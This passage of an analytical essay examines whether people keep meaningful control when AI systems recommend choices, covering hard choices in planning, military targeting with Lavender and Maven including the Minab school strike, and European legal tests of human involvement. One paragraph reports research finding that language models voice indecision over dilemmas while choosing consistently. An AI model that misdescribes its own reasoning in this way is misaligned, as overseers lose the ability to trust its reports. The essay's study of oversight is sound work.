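The third premise is the weakest. An official who drifts into the first plan expresses no particular end, so an open choice only gives her an opportunity to express one. It is also doubtful whether the ends should be hers. Raz's clarinettist is choosing his own life, whereas the official is choosing for a city, and a doctor's fondness for musicians would be a bad reason to give one of them a kidney. In public decisions, a council or hospital should usually make the commitment, through a procedure that the people affected can challenge. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) recommend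 something similar in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the problem as one of vagueness and argue that resolving it takes deliberation among stakeholders as well as mathematics. A hospital might even commit to a lottery. Even if Chang is right about coins, fairness to both patients could justify a lottery, because fairness is a reason from outside the comparison of A with B.

If both plans were acceptable, what has the official lost? A student journalist asked Chang a similar question in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026). She compared AI to well-meaning parents who decide what career their child should have, whom to marry and where to live. Each decision may be sensible, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted. Suppose 50 cities face the same choice between a wall and storage, and all use a planner that values the riverbank at 19. If they follow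 its recommendations, all 50 will build walls. Each city will get an acceptable plan, but the software company will have decided what all 50 riverbanks look like. Some cities would probably have kept theirs open if they had thought about it themselves.

The planner doesn't take over the decision if the official sees both plans, knows that the choice between them depends on the price put on the riverbank, and chooses the wall because she puts flood protection first. It also doesn't take over if the council set that price.

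A planner might instead predict what she would commit to. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang accepts that machines can make such predictions but denies that they can make the commitment for us. The predictions are also hard to base on past choices. As Goodman notes, if someone chooses one of two options on a par, we can't infer that she thinks it at least as good as the other. Suppose the official chose a wall for one district last year. A planner that learns from her choices might infer that she values riverbanks below 20, and recommend walls from then on. That would be correct if she had committed to putting flood protection first, but wrong if she had merely drifted. Her choice looks the same in both cases, so the planner would have to ask her whether she had made that commitment.

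The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the list. A planner takes over direction when it settles an open choice using weights that no responsible person or body has adopted, and the approver doesn't know the choice was open.

### Abstain, display or ask

Designers could have the system abstain. Goodman writes that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve", and Kozlovski reads him as saying that systems should make no recommendation in these cases. But Goodman doesn't describe such a system. His main example is hiring software meant to treat men and women fairly. One definition of fairness requires that men and women have equal chances of a job offer, while another requires this only among qualified applicants. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, hiring exactly the qualified applicants satisfies the second definition but not the first.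 Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par and that people have to commit to one before engineers can build it in. The conflict alone doesn't show that they are on a par, because two definitions can conflict even if one is better. But his example suggests a useful division of labour, in which people settle a hard choice once and the system then makes recommendations on that basis.

A planner could also show the remaining options and their trade-offs. It would recommend a plan only if that plan scored highest at every reasonable set of prices. Otherwise, it would show every plan that scored highest at some of them. For example, if reasonable prices for moving a household run from 250,000 to 500,000 euros, the buyout of 200 households scores between 20 and 70. This is always below the storage plan's score, so the planner can leave the buyout out. It would show the wall and the storage,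 and explain that the choice depends on how much an open riverbank is worth.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a related method, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts. It argues that such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". This is true, but if a person should do the weighing, deferring it to her is an advantage. A more serious problem is that someone has to decide which prices are reasonable. If the company set the range for the riverbank at 10 to 19, the wall would always win, and the official would never learn that the storage was a serious alternative. She therefore needs to see the range and be able to change it.

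Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and ask a person to commit. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project with engineers to develop this idea. In recruitment, the system would apply the criteria it was given and flag a hard choice between candidates. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most in this case, and its answer would also shape the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also prototyping an app that guides people through hard personal choices and draws out commitments they might make. These are one-year efforts with simplified models, so it is too early to know how well the approach would work in a real personnel department.

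A planner that asks an official for a commitment could apply her answer too widely. She may want to put flood protection first beside a port but not beside a park, so the planner should ask how far her commitment extends.

### Too many hard choices

Kozlovski objects that if reasons often fail to settle a choice, a system that abstains whenever this happens could be nearly useless. If Raz is right, it happens most of the time. But a system doesn't need to treat all open choices alike. Suppose a planning system encounters 60 such choices in a year. It could settle 50 at random because they concern things like the colour of a railing, settle six using priorities the council has already adopted, and bring only four to the official. Someone still has to decide which choices are trivial, and the city should be able to inspect the 50 the system settled by itself.

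The system also has to recognise open choices. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that current language models can't identify them in the relevant sense, although an advanced model will probably say that a choice is hard when asked. What a model says about a choice may also differ from how it chooses. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) studied how models respond to moral dilemmas. According to Harvard's Ash Center, the models expressed anguish but then chose consistently, whereas people in earlier research chose roughly at random when they were truly undecided. This suggests that the models had a hidden ranking of values. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on allocating kidneys. The models expressed indecision in very few cases, and even the most hesitant model did so far less often than people. Newer models may behave differently, but a model's description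 of a choice as finely balanced is not enough to show that it is. It is more reliable to test whether the recommendation changes across a range of reasonable weights.

Even if the system recognises an open choice, the person may not want to make it. Kozlovski worries that people who see several reasonable options will become perplexed and stop contesting what the system recommends. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes a message from a fictional patient with early breast cancer who must choose between two operations. The first offers 98% five-year survival with a 15% risk of recurrence. The second offers 97% survival with a 4% risk, but recovery takes longer and it would affect her body image more. Her oncologist and therapist disagree, she has four days to book, and she begs the AI to "just choose".

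Simply refusing to choose would leave her as exhausted as before, but if the AI chose for her, she would live with the results without ever having seen how it weighed the options. It could instead narrow the choice by pointing out that the survival rates are almost the same, so she is mainly choosing between a lower risk of recurrence and an easier recovery with less change to her body. It could then ask which she would find harder to give up. If she still wanted someone else to decide, she could ask her oncologist, knowing that both operations were reasonable.

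Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome machines leaving nobody responsible. The argument is most appealing when a doctor would otherwise feel guilty for years about a patient she turned down. But a hospital can relieve her of much of that burden by adopting a rule or a lottery, and the patient's family would still have someone to question.

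The flood official might be unable to decide between two good plans and take whichever is listed first. The city can check for this by having the planner show the two plans in random order. If the order makes no difference, officials should choose the first plan listed about half the time, whichever plan they prefer. If they choose it 45 times out of 50, the order is determining most of their choices.

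## Approval of AI proposals in military targeting and planning

Armed forces now use software that proposes targets and plans, and a person makes the final decision, much as in the flood example. But the flood official has weeks to decide and can send a list back, while military staff may have to judge hundreds of proposals in a day. Approving a bad one can kill people.

### Where the software comes in

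Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes US targeting in six steps, following the journalist Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in particular scenarios.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions.
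4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for units.

Software can speed up several of these steps. Whoever approves a strike therefore depends on earlier choices about which sites went into the database, how analysts labelled them, and which ones the software ranked highest.

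Rules on autonomous weapons may not cover software that only recommends targets, because it does not engage them itself, even if the operator approves every recommendation. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that the focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might be more influential. They also distrust the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, which it may instead weaken.

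The law of armed conflict still applies when AI proposes an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that the people who use a system must comply with the law, so they have to judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC wants states to review the legality of decision support software that affects how they use weapons, and to consider automation bias in those reviews. It worries that someone will launch an attack based solely on the software's output and so become a "human rubber stamp".

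### Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli systems used in Gaza after October 2023 made this worry concrete. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. According to the same accounts, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

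The Israeli army rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outlets such as Responsible Statecraft now report the 10% figure as fact, though it seems to come from the same officers.

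Twenty seconds is very short, but Horowitz and Scharre credit a fighter pilot with meaningful control even though he may also have only seconds. What the officers checked is more revealing than how long they took. Their check would stop a strike if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to a brother who had never fought. It tested the target's sex, but not whether the army could lawfully attack him. If the officers are right, the approval was a formality on the question that mattered most, whereas if the army is right, an analyst's own examination could have stopped the strike. The army could do much to settle the dispute by publishing how often its analysts rejected recommended targets, and why.

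### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts review huge amounts of drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now generates targets, matches munitions to them, and assesses the damage after strikes.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, or about 340 a day.

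Maven included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, but reports differ on what Claude did. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. Defense One, however, says Claude makes Maven easier to operate and helps coordinate its other components, but does not directly recommend targets.

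The disagreement may be partly about what "the system" refers to, since the Post's description, as The Decoder relays it, fits Maven as a whole. There is good evidence that Maven recommended targets and included Claude, but it is less clear that Claude picked any of the targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) goes furthest, reporting that Claude ranked targets semi-autonomously and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, an officer who relied on the justification to check the ranking would have been using output from the same software that produced the ranking.

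The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. It also notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack. But a person with final authority can still approve whatever appears on the screen, so we also need to know how much time and information the staff had.

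In an interview excerpt broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, and assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to 2.4 minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his comparison probably leaves out many people who collected the intelligence or reviewed the results. Still, 2.4 minutes is enough time to read a summary of a target but hardly enough to look for what the summary omits.

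Supporters of such systems say that they make targeting more accurate and reduce civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept into the early use of Maven in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after its introduction. This undercuts the claim that the software had already made strikes safer, though it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

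### Software that writes plans

A commander also has to decide how to use the forces available. Military planners call a proposed way of carrying out a mission a course of action. In 2025, the US Air Force tested software that helps produce courses of action in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Breaking Defense reported the main results of the first experiment, and those of the second in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley (2026) reported those of the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release.

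| Experiment | People alone | With AI | Quality of the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Not all plans viable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute | 97% of plans viable for the best system |

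All these figures come from the Air Force, which presented many of them as initial results. Its accounts of the second experiment also differ in tone. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Henley's official announcement, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the software was about as accurate as people. It also mentioned a case in which only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though one change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90%. Both accounts could be true, since people also make many mistakes in such exercises.

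The third experiment's result is impressive, but it compares the best of several systems with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may partly explain why fewer than half of the human plans were viable. The organisers also introduced weather by hand, as events such as airfield closures. The 97% is therefore little evidence about the sort of mistake General Claude described.

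Even so, better plans could give a commander more control. Suppose each human plan has a 48% chance of being viable, independently of the others. A commander who receives three has a 14% chance of getting none that would work, in which case choosing carefully makes little difference. Ten plans with a 97% chance each would almost always give her several workable ones. But there is a 26% chance that at least one would fail, and she may not notice its flaw if it is subtle.

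AI tools can also produce more plans than a commander has time to review. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to look through the solutions to one problem and almost 17 hours to look through all 6,000. Someone therefore has to build a filter or a ranking, which determines what the commander sees.

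The Air Force does not say in its announcements whether the plans changed when the commander's aims did. A viable plan would work, but it may not serve her purpose. Testers could instruct the same software first to destroy an air defence network as quickly as possible, and then to accept a two-day delay if this kept a hospital's electricity on. If it produced the same list of plans both times, the commander could at best choose among plans that her aims had not shaped.

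First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An officer who revises a draft plan to fit her own reasoning has more influence over the result than one who picks a plan unchanged, although the parts she keeps may still reflect priorities that nobody has asked her about.

### What a commander's approval adds

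The legal researcher Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that human approval gives AI targeting systems an illusory legitimacy. The law often requires a judgement about context. For instance, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only while doing so, so someone has to judge what he is doing at the time. Software that generates targets finds patterns in data and presents the result as a target ready to attack. The operator lacks the context needed to assess that result, but the approval reassures the public that somebody took care. Villar therefore thinks that Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons may not be a sufficient limit.

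Villar does not object to systems that merely present information and leave people to work out which targets are lawful. The distinction is useful but not sharp, since a map that shows some buildings in red is already close to a recommendation. A recommendation also doesn't have to cut operators off from the context. If they can open the images behind it, see how old they are and spend an hour studying them, they may understand the target better than they would have without the software. Villar's criticism therefore applies most clearly where an army gives its operators neither the time nor the means to do this.

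Wood is more favourable, and thinks such systems can extend a commander's will, as his thermostat extends his own. A commander can state her aims and limits before the software proposes anything. Armies already work this way with human staff, who try to produce plans that fit the "commander's intent". This practice resembles the normative agenda of Baum and colleagues. A quick approval need not be a formality, because if the commander's instructions shaped the list of proposals, she may have done most of the directing before she saw it.

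This depends on whether her intent reaches the software. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that the larger aims reach it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. Defense One reports a similar criticism from Joshi, who sees no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets with the aims of the war. If they are right, Maven extended the commanders' wish to hit many targets quickly, but not their purpose in hitting them.

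Merel Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), holds that control is spread over the whole planning process and that we should not look for it in the last click. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates that others have chosen may know little about the target, but analysts, lawyers and planners have already considered it. If control had to lie with the pilot alone, much ordinary bombing would lack it, with or without AI. Ekelhof's view fits the broad definition of "the system" in the tracking condition.

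Spreading control over many people helps only if they can catch different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each miss half of all wrongly labelled targets. If they work independently from different evidence, only one wrong target in 32 gets past all five. If they all consult the same outdated record, later reviewers will probably miss whatever the first one missed, and five approvals may be hardly safer than one.

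### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September carried by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

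The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and play markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian protection teams reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one.

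The process met only part of the tracking condition. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that, according to military experts, the site would have come off the list had anyone identified it as a school. The people involved apparently accepted the reason not to bomb schools, and the process would have responded to a correct label. But it did not respond to the school itself, so in Nozick's terms it failed the conditional that if a school were there, the process would report one. It would have failed in the same way even if Maven had followed the commander's aims perfectly.

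Involving many people did not correct the mistake. A lawyer who reads that a site is a Revolutionary Guard facility will advise that it is a military target, and that advice will be sound if the label is correct. Albergotti notes that human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it, so more time with the same record might not have helped. They needed other evidence, such as the analyst's 2019 note or a comparison of old and new images. A civilian protection team would have looked for such evidence, though the officials could not say whether the team would have found enough to stop the strike.

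People had mislabelled the site years before, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI caused the error. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared the images or found the school online. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, but that figure has little bearing on a fixed site that was already in the database. Maven may still have contributed by moving the old label through the process so quickly that people had less chance to question it, and by giving some of them the impression that the software had already checked it.

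According to the officials, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The tracing condition concerns this expectation. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The gap between what staff expected and what Palantir accepts responsibility for is very close to the gap between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described in 2018.

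Taken literally, their definition might still be met, because it accepts someone who could have understood, even if they did not. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, so a senior officer could presumably have found this out. But it would be odd to say the process was under meaningful human control because someone could have read a contract, when people who relied on Maven misunderstood what it did.

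None of this establishes that the final approval was a formality. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target, and the public still does not know who approved it, what they saw or how long they looked. A careful approver who would have rejected a target with weak evidence might still have approved this one because the file was wrong.

Several of the ICRC's 16 recommendations on decision support, published ten months before the strike, address what went wrong. The ICRC recommends that users cross-check the software's output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and that armed forces practise "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. It also recommends that developers let users challenge an output and see how current the underlying data are. After the strike,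 Palantir added functions to Maven that review the intelligence again and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Even a date beside the site's label, showing when someone had last verified it, might have given a reviewer with only a few minutes a reason to look again.

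## Legal tests for meaningful human involvement

The public still doesn't know whether the person who approved the Minab strike seriously considered the target. European data protection regulators face the same uncertainty about more ordinary decisions. They must determine, for example, whether a manager rejected a job applicant or merely confirmed a rejection by software, because different rules apply in the two cases.

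### Why the law needed a test

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must then at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

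The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could have an employee confirm every refusal and claim that Article 22 no longer applied, even if the employee never disagreed with the software. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Under these guidelines, organisations can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and any oversight has to be more than a token gesture, though much of what that requires is left open.

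Article 22 protects individuals whose personal data an organisation processes, so it would not normally cover the flood official's choice between a wall and water storage. It could cover Herbert's rejection of April.

### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a credit-scoring company or the lender it supplied had made a decision about a loan applicant. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business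 partners made the decisions.

Article 22 applies if three conditions hold:

1. there is a decision;
2. the decision is based solely on automated processing;
3. it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

SCHUFA disputed the first condition. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score, which was clearly automated. For the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role.

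The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't because it lacked the information. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how it calculated the score, which the tracing condition would also support.

The phrase "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a refusal rate alone can't show that it applies. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The first refuses them because of the score, while the second examines their income and debts and finds that 95 can't afford the loan. An auditor could tell the banks apart by giving their staff the same files with higher scores. If the first bank now approved most of the applicants and the second still refused them, only the first would be drawing strongly on the score.

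### Red, amber and green candidates

In 2025, the Data (Use and Access) Act amended the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator, explains that involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A person who simply applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

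Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought they were using software to support decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was often making them. In the ICO's example, a tool scores each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of red candidates are solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

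Some invented numbers show how much of a process this can affect:

| Score | Candidates | What the manager does | Human decisions | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 40 | Reads all the answers, rejects 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Amber | 60 | Reads the answers of 30, rejects the others unread | 30 | 30 |
| Red | 100 | Glances at the scores and rejects everyone | 0 | 100 |

On these figures, 65% of the decisions are solely automated, even though one manager made all 200 with the same software. Her record would still look quite independent. If green means "progress" and red means "reject", the tool made a clear recommendation on 140 candidates, and she departed from it in 25 cases, or about 18%. In all 25, she rejected a green candidate. She would have rejected a red candidate with excellent answers, because she never read the red candidates' answers. An override rate is therefore useful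 only if it counts rejected greens separately from progressed reds.

The manager also had most of what she needed to make a real decision about the reds: the authority to keep them in, access to their answers, and presumably the competence to judge them. She may have been short of time, since the ICO found that employers couldn't consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. But even with enough time, she could have rejected the reds without reading their answers, so an employer can't establish meaningful involvement by pointing to a manager's job description.

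The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The second option could be better for a red candidate than the present arrangement, because she can contest the decision if she knows that software rejected her. If she believes that a manager weighed her application, she may not think there is anything to contest.

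The ICO also considered the recruiters who configure these tools. They set weights for qualities such as adaptability, so their reasons shape the scores. The ICO holds that this is not enough, because they set the weights long before anyone applies and so can't directly change the outcome for a particular person. This is much narrower than the philosophical account, in which designers and policy-makers can exercise control through the system they build. The narrower view makes sense for protecting individuals, because a weight chosen in January can't take account of an unusual career that a recruiter first sees in March. But under this test, an employer's careful thought about what the job requires does not count towards meaningful involvement, while a manager who reads every answer can pass even if she uses a software company's default weights.

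### What the reviewer needs

The Dutch regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it covers the human assessor, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. Digital Policy Alert describes these as requirements, but the regulator's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the document as practical help. The March draft has the same four parts and explains them with examples.

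In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but the assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. She improves the decision because she has information the algorithm lacks. In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that if assessors have no room to decide whether other facts are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. The reviewers in the Minab case had a similar problem because their record was outdated.

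Assessors also need to know how to make the decision and understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. In specialised fields such as medicine, one person may not have both kinds of knowledge, so the draft suggests using a team. It doesn't set a minimum time for a review because the time needed depends on the decision.

Formal authority to correct an algorithm may have little effect if people are afraid to use it. Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers could correct the result. But they read in their handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reports that advisers rarely went against the algorithm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*,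 a September 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited corrections.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must give operators a way to intervene, and operators must have the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions". The paper illustrates the last condition with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent them debt notices. Employees were responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Giving these employees more authority would probably not have protected the recipients.

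The Dutch draft suggests checking whether assessors really consider each case by having them decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, and by occasionally giving them a deliberately wrong result to see whether they object. The May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* from the EDPS includes similar exercises, along with a maximum workload per shift and records of all overrides. The exercises test what assessors do, which a signature can't show. However, the Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly.

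Neither regulator is making binding law. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation and that its checklist is not a formal compliance tool. Still, the paper goes further than the statutes in one respect. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume the system operates autonomously and to provide effective oversight. This would put the burden on the employer to show that its managers do more than click to accept recommendations.

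The EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions is less convincing. It works when there is a correct answer, such as whether the warehouse worker was really underperforming, but not when the reasons leave more than one option open. Someone who considers both options and commits to one is meaningfully involved, even if the other would have been just as reasonable.

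### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a different purpose from Article 22. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

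- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

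Article 14 mostly concerns what people are able to do. The tracing condition is similar, since it accepts someone who is "in a position to" understand a system even if she never tries. A provider could meet Article 14 with a hiring tool that explains its scores clearly and has a prominent override button, even if a manager at one of its customers rejects, without reading their applications, all the candidates the tool marks red. The manager's conduct would still matter under Article 22, so the two articles are complementary.

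The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 22 already applies, so for now it remains the more important protection for a rejected applicant.

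### How the factors relate to tracking and tracing

Five factors recur in these tests, though each text words them differently.

| Factor | What the person needs | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart | Power to change the result without fear of reprisal | Tracking, because her reasons must be able to affect the outcome |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and of the system's limits | Tracing, because she must understand what the system can do |
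| Time | A workload that allows her to examine the case | Both, since she can neither understand nor respond without it |
| Information | The relevant facts, including any the system ignored | Tracking of the facts, and the understanding that tracing requires |
| Real consideration | An actual judgement about this case | Tracking, because she must respond to the reasons she has |

The first four give a person the capacity to decide, and only the fifth requires her to use it. The red candidates show why checking the first four is not enough, though courts and regulators may be tempted to stop there because those four leave documents, such as training records and job descriptions. Even real consideration does not guarantee a good result, since a careful reviewer can still miss an error.

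The second half of tracing, that the person appreciates her own responsibility, has no clear place on the list, though fitting intentions come closest. The Dutch draft also says that training should emphasise that the decision affects a person, but that organisations should not punish assessors for mistakes, because fear makes them follow the algorithm. This is in some tension with asking assessors to accept responsibility. It helps to distinguish answering for a decision from taking the blame for it, because an adviser could have to explain a correction without the threat that the Polish trainer attached to it.

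### Overriding an output and composing a list

These tests work best for decisions with two possible outcomes. If the software recommends rejecting a candidate and the manager disagrees, she can override it and keep the candidate in, which is the only alternative. A plan may have hundreds of alternatives, and rejecting it does not provide a replacement.

A hypothetical caseworker is helping a woman who is looking for work and cares for her father every morning. Software proposes three training courses. The caseworker understands the software, has an hour to study the case, and may reject all three. She discusses them with the woman and picks the one nearest the woman's home. All five factors are present, and the caseworker has made a real selection. But all three courses are full-time, because the software ranks courses by how quickly past participants found jobs. An afternoon course would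 have suited the woman better, and an auditor checking the five factors would have no reason to look for it.

The regulators recognize part of this problem. The EDPS notes that software can frame choices and present filtered options, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes that an algorithm may leave an assessor with a yes-or-no choice where she could once have worked out a tailored solution. But most of their remedies, such as confidence scores, explanations and more time for review, help the assessor judge the options on the screen. The Dutch advice to let assessors add relevant factors could do more. If the caseworker can enter the woman's mornings as a constraint and get a new list, she is no longer confined to the first one.

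Recruitment is partly an exception because the options are people. When a manager chooses among the 40 candidates a tool has rated green, the tool has in effect removed the 100 it rated red. But each red-rated candidate has her own legal claim, unlike a course or flood plan left off a list, so the regulator examines her rejection as a separate decision.

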